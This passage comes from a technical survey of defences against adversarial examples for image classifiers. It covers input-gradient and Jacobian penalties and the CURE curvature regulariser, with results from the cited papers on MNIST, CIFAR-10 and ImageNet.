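The first term comes from w multiplying the gradient on its way back to the input, and the third pass computes it. The second comes from w also changing π, and only the fourth pass can compute it. The terms have opposite signs when the model is right. At a margin of 1, the first term is larger, and the penalty pushes a positive w towards zero. Above a margin of about 1.28, the second term is larger, and the penalty pushes w up, because a more confident model has a smaller loss gradient. Logistic regression failed in the same way in the previous section.

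It also makes λ hard to choose. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) found this penalty more sensitive to its weight than the alternatives they tried, probably because it vanishes as the network fits its training data. With 2,000 training images, the best λ was 50 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. The penalty still improved generalization, which was Drucker and Le Cun's original purpose. On the small MNIST set, it raised clean accuracy from 97.29% to 97.98% for a network that already used dropout, a standard technique against overfitting.

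Drucker and Le Cun worked out the derivatives by hand. This and slow hardware limited them to networks with two hidden layers. According to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), the first groups to consider the penalty against adversarial examples still had trouble with the derivative, so they used approximations such as penalising each layer separately. With automatic differentiation, the penalty now takes only a few lines of code.

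In a ReLU network, the penalty jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a unit on or off. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch of inputs smooths out most of these jumps, and Varga and colleagues saw no training problems that they could attribute to them.

### First trials as a defence

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the dual-norm penalties for all ℓp budgets and preferred the ℓ2 version, arguing that an ℓ1 penalty treats some directions in input space differently from others. They trained on inputs moved a fixed distance along the gradient, which is equivalent to the penalty to first order, avoids differentiating it, and roughly doubles the training time. On MNIST, a fully connected network's error fell from 0.94% to 0.78%, and on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network's error fell from 12.93% to 12.28%.

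Those errors were measured on clean images. To test robustness, Lyu's team used only random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. At 0.3, the penalty cut the fully connected network's MNIST error from 2.42% to 1.29%, but barely changed the CIFAR-10 error (16.88% to 16.80%). Random changes mostly cancel out, so even the MNIST improvement is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who chooses the change.

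In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested gradient-penalised networks against adversarial attacks. They penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient by double backpropagation and trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in many fonts). They attacked the networks with FGSM, a version of FGSM that aims for a chosen wrong class, and JSMA, which alters a few pixels at a time until the model predicts the target class.

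The penalised networks did well against adversarial examples made from another model. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the budget it was trained with, and the penalty was generally better above that. But the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made from their own gradients, which is the case that matters for worst-case robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose λ by accuracy on transferred examples, and the adversarial training they compared against was single-step, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. Their conclusion that the penalty works as well as adversarial training or better therefore doesn't extend to PGD training. Each batch took a little over twice as long as ordinary training with the penalty, and about three times as long with adversarial training.

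They also ran a pilot study in which 11 people looked at images that had fooled a model and named the most plausible label. For JSMA on MNIST, the subjects chose the attacker's target for 16.4% of the images made against the penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an ordinary one. For the targeted attack on SVHN, they did so for 46.3% and 40.0%. This suggests that an attacker more often had to change what the image showed to fool the penalised network, especially on MNIST, though the sample is small. When the researchers also counted mistakes that the subjects found reasonable, the differences had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

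Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the fairest of these early comparisons. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with unsquared ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, single-step attacks and seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. They then attacked all the trained networks with PGD. All the methods gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The choice of norm hardly mattered, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradients were almost exactly proportional. However, the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), a sixth of the usual budget. A linear approximation is much more accurate over so short a distance.

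### Why larger images make networks more vulnerable

Simon-Gabriel's team also asked how large the gradient is before any penalty acts on it. Consider a single neuron connected to d pixel values. To keep its output at a reasonable size, the usual initialisation draws random weights with variance 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, and the d small effects add up to about

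$$\varepsilon \cdot d\cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

√d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, so the same change per pixel does seven times as much damage at the larger size.

The team proved that deep ReLU networks behave the same way at initialisation. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Extra or wider layers add paths, but the initialisation shrinks the weights just enough to compensate. The mean squared derivative is 1/d for almost any architecture, though the proof doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections skip layers.

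Training could have changed this, so the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, while the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d. Since copied pixels add no information, the extra vulnerability must come from the networks. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall.

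### Finlay and Oberman's squared penalty

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, tried to make the penalty work at full scale. They minimise

$$\ell(x)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_*^2,$$

where the star marks the dual norm of the attack. The square comes from a different model of the attacker. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a cost of ‖δ‖²/(2c) for a change δ, so that larger changes are possible but expensive. On the linear approximation, the best change has length c‖g‖\* and a net gain of (c/2)‖g‖\*². If the curvature of the loss is never more than C, and c is below 1/C, the true net gain is at most

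$$\frac{c}{2(1-cC)}\,\|g\|_*^2.$$

With λ = c/(1 − cC), the penalised loss is then an upper bound on the post-attack loss minus the attacker's cost. Finlay and Oberman choose λ directly, without computing c or C. Their experiments also use ReLU networks, whose kinks rule out any finite C, so the proof motivates the penalty but doesn't apply to the networks they trained.

They replaced double backpropagation with a finite difference. For the ℓ2 norm, each update works as follows:

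1. Compute g with one forward and one backward pass, and divide it by its length to get a direction d.
2. Treat d as a constant, so that training does not differentiate through it.
3. Compute the loss again at x + hd, for a small step h.
4. Add the penalty below to the training loss and backpropagate to the weights as usual.

$$\|g\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

For an ℓ∞ attack, d is the sign of the gradient divided by √N, where N is the number of pixel values. The result approximates ‖g‖₁²/N, and λ absorbs the factor 1/N. On CIFAR-10 networks, Finlay and Oberman found this method about 50% faster than double backpropagation. According to Varga and colleagues, *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* had already compared the loss at a training point with the loss at an attacked copy.

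Finlay and Oberman point out that the penalty has the added benefit of discouraging curvature in the loss, because the difference in loss includes any departure from a straight line between x and x + hd. But their step was h = 0.01, while a change of 8/255 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74. If h is on the same scale, the penalty directly covers less than a hundredth of that distance.

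### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman compared the squared ℓ1 penalty with seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods and used the result of the most effective attack on each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.06 |
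| PGD-7, budget 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.82 |
| PGD-7, budget 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.10 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.15 |

They describe adversarial training as better by about 5%, which is roughly the gap at 8/255 between the stronger penalty and the network trained for 2/255. That network is better than the penalty in all three accuracy columns. The penalty is 12.7 points behind the network trained for 8/255, although its clean accuracy is higher. The penalty's clear advantage is that it takes half the time.

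Against ℓ2 attacks, the network trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1 was more robust than both PGD networks. Its average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the better PGD network. But both PGD networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network's clean accuracy was only 79.69%.

The ImageNet result attracted more notice because training was fast. Other groups had used dozens or hundreds of GPUs for more than a week to train adversarially on ImageNet. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with the squared ℓ2 penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They measured top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels, a much easier test than ranking it first. The network trained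 with λ = 1 had 89.74% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack was 47.21% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 4.07% at 8/255. The corresponding figures for the ordinary network were 93.06%, 9.79% and 1.06%. Finlay and Oberman did not have the resources to train a network adversarially for comparison, so the experiment shows that the penalty scales to ImageNet, but not how much robustness it gives up relative to adversarial training.

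### Bounds for single images and tests for gradient masking

By 2019, any defence based on small gradients was suspected of gradient masking. Partly to address this, Finlay and Oberman used three attacks besides PGD: the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss depends on the decision boundary; the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients; and LogBarrier, which does not search only near the clean image. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but another attack found a closer one for a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

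They also derived lower bounds on how far an attacker must move an image, using a loss r(x) equal to the highest probability of any wrong class minus that of the correct one. This loss is negative when the model is right, and an attack succeeds once it reaches zero. If r never rises faster than K per unit of distance, the attacker has to move the image at least −r(x)/K. This simple bound was useless for ℓ∞ attacks because K has to be at least as large as the steepest slope of r anywhere.

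A tighter bound uses the gradient at the image itself. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount, over all images and all changes within ε, by which r exceeds its linear approximation. No change within the budget can succeed if

$$-r(x)\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|\nabla r(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon).$$

For the CIFAR-10 network with the stronger ℓ2 penalty, the average gradient norm was 0.35 and ω(0.5) was 0.02. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an image with an average gradient is therefore safe if the correct class leads by at least 0.195. For the ordinary network, the figures were 3.05 and 1.80, so the required lead is 3.3. No image with an average gradient can meet that requirement, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

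The inequality explains why small gradients are not enough. A defence can shrink them by making all classes nearly equally probable, but then the lead shrinks too. The gradient can also be small at x while ω is large, which is how masking is usually understood. Nobody can compute ω for a deep network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling images and fitting a distribution to the largest values they found. This made the bound a heuristic. For three of the CIFAR-10 results in the table, the attacks caused more errors than the bound allowed, which shows that it was wrong. The largest miss was for the λ = 0.1 network at 2/255, where the bound on the error was 19.40% and the attacks reached 24.92%. For the λ = 1 network at 8/255, the figures were 55.30% and 58.69%.

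Randomised smoothing provided a firmer check. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and it can certify, with high statistical confidence, that no small ℓ2 change alters the result. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% for the penalised network, 8% for the ordinary one and 57% for the best network trained for smoothing. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network's single prediction, but these results and those of the gradient-free attack together make it unlikely that masking accounts for most of the improvement.

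### Flat at every training point, steep in between

A more basic objection to all these penalties is that they act only at the training points. A large network could reduce them to zero by learning a function like a staircase, flat at every training point and steep somewhere between them. An attacker would then only have to move an input across the nearest steep part to change the output.

Varga and colleagues tested whether training finds such functions. They fitted a ReLU network to 100 noisy points on the curve sin(5x), with a penalty on the slope at those points. The fitted curve became smoother everywhere, and at the best penalty strength its squared error on the true curve fell by a factor of ten. To check that the network could have represented a staircase, they added a second point 0.001 to the right of each original point, with the same value, and trained again. The network fitted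 these tiny flat steps, so gradient descent had not found a staircase in the first experiment even though the network could represent one and the penalty alone would have allowed it.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from a one-dimensional curve whose points are on average 0.02 apart, while photographs have thousands of dimensions and lie much further apart. Finlay and Oberman's estimates of ω are more relevant because they describe image classifiers at some distance from the data. At an ℓ2 distance of 1, the stronger penalty cut ω from 3.13 to 0.05, about the same as PGD training at 8/255 (0.06). The penalised networks were evidently flat around the data points as well as at them.

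Simon-Gabriel's team, however, found that gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images as training went on. Catastrophic overfitting also shows that gradient descent can find a function with a misleading slope at the data when the training objective favours one. The staircase is therefore a risk to test for in each trained network, and Varga's experiment doesn't rule it out for image classifiers.

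### Why adversarial training was ahead in 2019

Finlay and Oberman concede in their introduction that gradient penalties had so far not been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. The earlier evidence for the penalties came from weak attacks, small images, comparisons with single-step methods or very small budgets. Finlay and Oberman's results suggest why the budget mattered. Their best penalised network was 1.7 points behind the best PGD network at 2/255 and 12.7 points behind at 8/255. A penalty extrapolates from the slope at one point, and that extrapolation should become less accurate as the distance grows.

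Researchers also suspected the penalties of gradient masking. In 2019, new methods made multi-step adversarial training much faster on large datasets, which reduced the penalties' speed advantage. Researchers had a low opinion of gradient penalties until 2024, when experiments with smooth activation functions on ImageNet gave much better results.

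## Penalising the Jacobian of all outputs

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian. With cross-entropy,

$$g = J^\top(\pi-y),$$

where π holds the class probabilities and y marks the correct class. When a model is confidently right, every weight in this sum is close to zero, so g is small whatever J is. A penalty on J itself has no such weights. It limits how fast every logit can change, including the logits of classes that look very unlikely at the clean input.

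### What the loss gradient misses

Suppose the two-pixel model has a third class with the logit z₃ = 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 3.6. At x = (0.6, 0.4) the three logits are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.4, and the Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 6, and the loss gradient has length 1.66. Multiplying all three logits by ten doesn't change the predicted classes or move the decision boundaries, but it reduces the loss gradient's length to 0.0019 and raises the Frobenius norm to 60. Therefore, unlike a gradient penalty, a Jacobian penalty doesn't reward a network for becoming more confident.

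The loss gradient can also be zero because opposing effects cancel. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the logit of one wrong class, darkening it raises the logit of another at the same rate, and both classes are equally probable. If no other logit depends on the pixel, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero, although an attacker could succeed in either direction. *ROAD* (2026) describes a similar problem in training image generators, where a second network, the critic, gives each image many scores. A penalty on the gradient of the average score has no effect if the individual gradients cancel, so the method penalises the critic's whole Jacobian.

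### Distance to the decision boundary

The Jacobian also gives an estimate of how far an attacker has to move an input. Let c be the correct class and k a wrong one, and write J_c and J_k for their rows. If the logits were linear, a change δ would turn the gap between the two logits into

$$z_c-z_k+(J_c-J_k)\cdot\delta.$$

The attacker reaches the boundary when this is zero. The shortest such δ points against J_c − J_k, and its length is the gap divided by the length of that vector. The nearest boundary is then at a distance of

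$$d=\min_{k\ne c}\frac{z_c-z_k}{\|J_c-J_k\|_2}.$$

In the example, class 2 is 1/3.61 = 0.277 away and class 3 is 1.2/6 = 0.2 away, so class 3 is the easier target even though class 2 has the higher logit. For an ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ1 norm replaces the ℓ2 norm in the denominator, and both distances happen to be 0.2.

The link to the Frobenius norm comes from Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. The difference between two rows is never longer than √2 times the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix, so

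$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\min_{k\ne c}(z_c-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}.$$

Here the lower bound is 0.118 and the exact distance is 0.2. In a deep network, the bound holds only for the linearised distance, so the real boundary may be closer if the logits curve.

Minimising cross-entropy widens the gap in the numerator and the penalty shrinks the denominator, so together they should push the decision boundary away from the input. But a small Jacobian norm alone is not evidence of robustness, because dividing all the logits by ten makes the norm ten times smaller without changing any input's distance to the boundary.

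### Which norm to penalise

The Jacobian turns a ball of input changes into an ellipsoid of logit changes, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. In the example they are 5.42 and 2.57. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, while the spectral norm is the largest singular value. The spectral norm is an operator norm. The (p, q) operator norm is the largest change in the logits, measured in the ℓq norm, that an input change with ℓp norm 1 can cause.

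| Norm | What it equals | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | root of the sum of squared entries | 6.00 |
| (2, 2), or spectral | largest singular value | 5.42 |
| (2, ∞) | largest ℓ2 norm of a row | 5.39 |
| (1, 2) | largest ℓ2 norm of a column | 5.20 |
| (∞, ∞) | largest ℓ1 norm of a row | 7.00 |
| (∞, 2) | no simple formula | 7.07 |

Each row of the Jacobian corresponds to a logit and each column to a pixel, so the (2, ∞) norm measures the sensitivity of the most sensitive logit, and the (1, 2) norm measures the influence of the most influential pixel. The (∞, 2) norm would suit the usual image benchmarks, but computing it is NP-hard because it requires maximising the quadratic δᵀJᵀJδ over a box, the same kind of problem that made the second-order ℓ∞ penalty intractable.

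Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, expect the spectral norm to work better against ℓ2 attacks than the Frobenius norm, because the most damaging input change for a linearised network lies along the singular vector with the largest singular value. The two norms can't differ by much when there are few classes. With ten logits, the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the spectral norm. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the factor could reach about 32.

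The distance formula depends on differences between rows of the Jacobian, which none of these norms measures exactly. For example, adding the same vector to every row changes the Frobenius norm but not the predictions. An older method, cross-Lipschitz regularisation, penalises the squared differences between all pairs of rows. The choice between this penalty and the squared Frobenius norm should matter little in practice, because a network can subtract the average logit from all its logits in the last layer. This leaves its predictions unchanged and lowers the Frobenius norm as much as adding a shared vector to the rows can. The sum over pairs is then an exact multiple of the squared Frobenius norm.

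### Estimating the Frobenius norm from one random projection

Automatic differentiation gives one row of the Jacobian per backward pass, so computing its exact Frobenius norm takes ten passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, remove the dependence on the number of classes C with a random projection. If v is a random vector of length 1 in the space of logits, then

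$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J^\top v\|_2^2 .$$

At each training step, the algorithm of Hoffman and colleagues does the following:

1. Draw C numbers from a normal distribution for each image, and scale them to length 1 to get v.
2. Compute the single number v·z from the logits z.
3. Backpropagate it to the input, which gives Jᵀv.
4. Multiply the squared length of Jᵀv by C, average over the batch, and add the result to the loss with a weight of λ/2.
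5. Backpropagate to the weights, which takes double backpropagation as in the gradient penalties.

A single estimate can be far off. In the three-class example, the true value is 36, but v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 58.2 and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 0.6. The variance of the estimate is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times its squared mean. For ten classes, the standard deviation can therefore be up to 122% of the true value for one image, but only about 12% for the average over a batch of 100. On MNIST, Hoffman's team found almost no difference in accuracy or Jacobian norm between networks trained with one projection, three projections and the exact norm. Varga and colleagues had already used the same projection to improve generalisation, also without losing accuracy. They found it slightly better to penalise the Jacobian of the logits than that of the probabilities.

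Training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST, and up to twice as long for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. This is far less time than PGD training takes, and about the same as training with the gradient penalties.

### Early tests against attacks

Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. On MNIST this gave slightly better accuracy and robustness than using the penalty from the start, and it lets the method improve networks that are already trained. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly towards the nearest linearised boundary until the prediction changes. The distances below are the average length of the change that altered the prediction, as a percentage of the length of the image.

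| Defence | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% |

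The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance to DeepFool's adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy. But the adversarial training in this comparison followed Goodfellow's early recipe and hardly helped, so the table doesn't show how the penalty compares with PGD training. The other two attacks were FGSM and JSMA, and the input-gradient penalty did better than the Jacobian penalty against JSMA on MNIST. DeepFool also uses the linearised distance that the penalty is meant to increase, so it could miss a closer adversarial example if the Jacobian at the clean image were misleading.

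The Jacobian penalty's advantage over cross-Lipschitz regularisation is surprising because the two penalties are closely related. It may come from the strengths of the penalties, or from Jakubovitz and Giryes taking the square root of the Jacobian term but not of the cross-Lipschitz term.

Hoffman's team used stronger attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty alone beat adversarial training against both, but the baseline was again weak. It trained on single-step changes of at most 0.01 to pixel values between 0 and 1, while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the penalty still helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but adding it to adversarial training gave mixed results against PGD. The team suspected that PGD was overestimating the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which they had not tuned carefully, also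 failed to fool the 18-layer network on some images at any distance, so it would be worth checking for gradient masking.

The penalty reduced the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST, where accuracy did not change significantly, and from 115.1 to 4.0 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Hoffman and colleagues take the smaller norm as a sign of wider margins, but part of the fall could come from smaller logits. Their experiments with different penalty strengths are better evidence. Strengthening the penalty could typically double the distance needed to fool a network before its clean accuracy fell much. An ImageNet experiment, with a single run at each strength, also showed better robustness to attacks, though not to random noise.

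### PGD training as an operator-norm penalty

The theorem of Roth and colleagues states when adversarial training and a Jacobian penalty are the same thing. It concerns an attacker who tries to move the logits as far as possible, and a training objective of

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|_q .$$

If the logits are linear throughout the budget, a perturbation δ changes them by Jδ, and the maximum size of this change is, by definition, ε times the (p, q) operator norm of J. The theorem also shows that PGD on this objective performs the same calculation as the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the largest singular value.

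In the ℓ2 case, the gradient of ‖Jδ‖₂ with respect to δ points along JᵀJδ. If the step size is infinite, the new gradient outweighs the old position, and the projection shortens the result to length ε. One PGD step therefore multiplies δ by JᵀJ and rescales it, which is one step of the power method. In the three-class example, if δ initially changes only pixel 1, the logit change per unit of input change is 3.00. It rises to 4.75, 5.38 and 5.42 after one, two and three steps, and after the third δ points almost exactly along the most damaging direction.

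The theorem needs these assumptions:

- The network is piecewise linear, and the whole budget lies within one linear piece, so that no ReLU switches on or off.
- The step size goes to infinity, whereas practical PGD takes small steps.
- The attack maximises an ℓq distance between clean and attacked logits.
- p and q are each 1, 2 or ∞.

The third assumption excludes standard adversarial training, whose attack maximises cross-entropy. The class probabilities then determine which combination of the Jacobian's rows each step follows, so the iteration is no longer the power method. The first assumption is very restrictive for an ordinary network, whose linear pieces are tiny. But Roth's team found that networks trained adversarially or with the spectral penalty stay close to linear over the whole perturbation budget used in training. The correspondence may therefore hold roughly once training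 has succeeded, even if not at the start.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. They chose penalty strengths so that the penalised networks had the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained ones, then attacked both sets of networks with ten-step PGD. The networks trained with the spectral penalty were as robust as the adversarially trained ones over a range of budgets, for both a seven-layer network and a much larger one. A penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, which does not depend on the data, barely helped. Ten steps is a moderate test, but the team reports the same conclusions with more steps.

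Roth and colleagues use the theorem to explain why input-gradient penalties and single-step training are weaker. Each makes only one pass back through the Jacobian, which is generally not enough to find the most damaging direction. But PGD's repeated passes require a lot of computation, and they report that the spectral penalty takes as much as PGD training, so the equivalence doesn't offer a faster method. The random-projection estimate takes little computation because it averages over directions in logit space without looking for the worst one.

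### Jacobian penalties in 2025 and 2026

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, looked for a norm between these extremes. They penalise the two-to-infinity norm of the Jacobian, which is the largest ℓ2 norm of any row. They write the Jacobian with one row per pixel value, so their penalty is the (1, 2) norm in the table above. It limits the influence of the most influential pixel.

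The power method is unreliable for this norm. On a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it has a 29.5% chance of starting on the wrong row, staying there and returning 1 instead of 2. Tsyganov's team estimates the squared length of every row at once by multiplying random vectors of ones and minus ones by the matrix and its transpose. They then pick the row with the largest estimate and compute its length exactly. In training, this took five products with the Jacobian, four of them in parallel, compared with one for the Frobenius penalty and three in sequence for the spectral penalty.

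They trained the same residual network on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and attacked it with two steps of PGD at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the new two-to-infinity penalty. On TinyImageNet, it was 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4% respectively, and 20.0% with the spectral penalty. The two-to-infinity penalty did best on both datasets, but the gains are small and the attack is very weak. The unpenalised network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 24.4% against one step to 11.7% against two, so more steps would probably lower all of these figures. The perturbation limit is also a quarter of the usual one for images of this size. The method looks more useful for clean accuracy, which rose by up to a point on CIFAR-100 even when they applied the penalty only once every 50 training steps.

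Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returns to penalising each layer separately. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies an activation function φ, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \varphi'(a_i)^2\,\|W_i\|_2^2,$$

where aᵢ is the input to unit i's activation function and Wᵢ is the unit's row of weights. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's own Jacobian, and DREG averages it over the layers. It needs no backward pass to the input, so it takes little extra computation. The drawback is that a layer may amplify a direction that the next layer ignores, which does no harm to the output but still raises the penalty. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier findings that layer-wise penalties lower clean accuracy and add little robustness.

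In 960 training runs on small fully connected networks, DREG reached an average accuracy of 76.70%, compared with 76.36% for an input-gradient penalty and 76.27% for no penalty. Its lead over dropout was not statistically significant. Martnishn tested it with wrong labels and random noise but did not test it against adversarial attacks, and warns against extending the results to such attacks.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry et al., 2026) is a more theoretical study of which Jacobian is best when training examples are too few or too unrelated to constrain one another. For a network without offsets, the logits at x are Jx. The gap between the logits of classes c and k is then (J_c − J_k)·x, which is at most ‖J_c − J_k‖₂‖x‖₂, so the linearised distance to the boundary can't exceed the length of the input. It reaches that limit when every row of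 the Jacobian is a multiple of x. In the original two-pixel model, this distance is 0.277. Replacing each row with its component along x leaves both logits at x unchanged, raises the distance to 0.721, and lowers the Frobenius norm from 2.65 to 1.14. A Frobenius penalty favours rows that are multiples of x because any component of a row at right angles to x adds to the norm without affecting the logits at x.

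This describes the locally linear model at each training point, and gives little information about unseen images or how far the linear region extends. Walker and colleagues also found that stronger data augmentation weakened the alignment, so the theory may not apply well to image classifiers trained in the usual way. They tested the penalty mainly on how quickly networks start to generalise after fitting their training data, and in one MNIST experiment it shortened this delay from 2,070 epochs to 329. Their PGD test used kernel machines for tabular data instead of networks. Initialising these from the covariance of the data lowered the attack's success rate from 71.6% to 68.3%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2%.

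They also tried increasing the penalty during adversarial training on 1,000 MNIST images. At high strengths, the Jacobian at the training points went to zero and accuracy collapsed, because a network with a zero Jacobian is constant around each of those points.

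## Penalising curvature along the gradient direction: CURE

The penalties so far act on first derivatives. CURE (curvature regularization), introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, acts on second derivatives by penalising the difference between the input gradient at the clean input and the gradient at a nearby point in the direction of an attack. The idea came from studying networks that adversarial training had made robust.

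### Curvature before and after adversarial training

The team took a ResNet-18 that had finished ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and trained it for another 20 epochs on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. Starting from a trained network helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training. They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 random test images. In the original network, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones, and the same happened on SVHN.

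With a budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy against single-step FGSM, but only 0.2% against twenty-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. When the gradient hardly changes within the budget, one step along it ends close to the worst point, so further steps add little.

The gradient also became more closely aligned with the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Over 1,000 test images, the average cosine between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90, where 1 means exact alignment. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even in the original network, an attacker who follows the gradient also moves partly in the direction in which the slope grows fastest.

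### How curvature brings the boundary closer

To relate curvature to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli's team replaced the loss of a two-class model with its second-order expansion. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes. With cross-entropy, the change comes at a loss of log 2, so c = log 2 − ℓ(x). Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive, and u its eigenvector. The smallest change r that fools the quadratic model then satisfies

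$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right)\ \le\ \|r\|_2\ \le\ \frac{|g\cdot u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g\cdot u)^2}}-1\right).$$

For the lower bound, suppose the attacker moves the input a distance a. The slope adds at most ‖g‖a to the loss, and the curvature adds at most ½νa². The attack can't succeed until these add up to c, and solving that quadratic for a gives the left-hand side. The right-hand side is the length of one attack that works, a step along u in whichever direction is uphill, so the smallest successful change can't be longer.

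Both bounds shrink as curvature grows. The table gives the upper bound for each of the two measured cosines, with ‖g‖ and c set to 1.

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, cosine 0.43 | Upper bound, cosine 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

An eigenvalue of 4 halves the guaranteed distance, and raising it to 12 cuts the remaining distance by a third. The bounds coincide when the gradient points exactly along u, so at the higher cosine they nearly determine the true distance.

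These bounds hold for the quadratic model but not necessarily for the network. In the two-pixel model the gradient lies along u, so both formulas give 0.285, while the first-order estimate, c/‖g‖, is 0.392. The true ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.277, slightly less than the lower bound, because the loss's curvature is greater on the way to the boundary than at the clean input.

### From the Frobenius norm to a difference of two gradients

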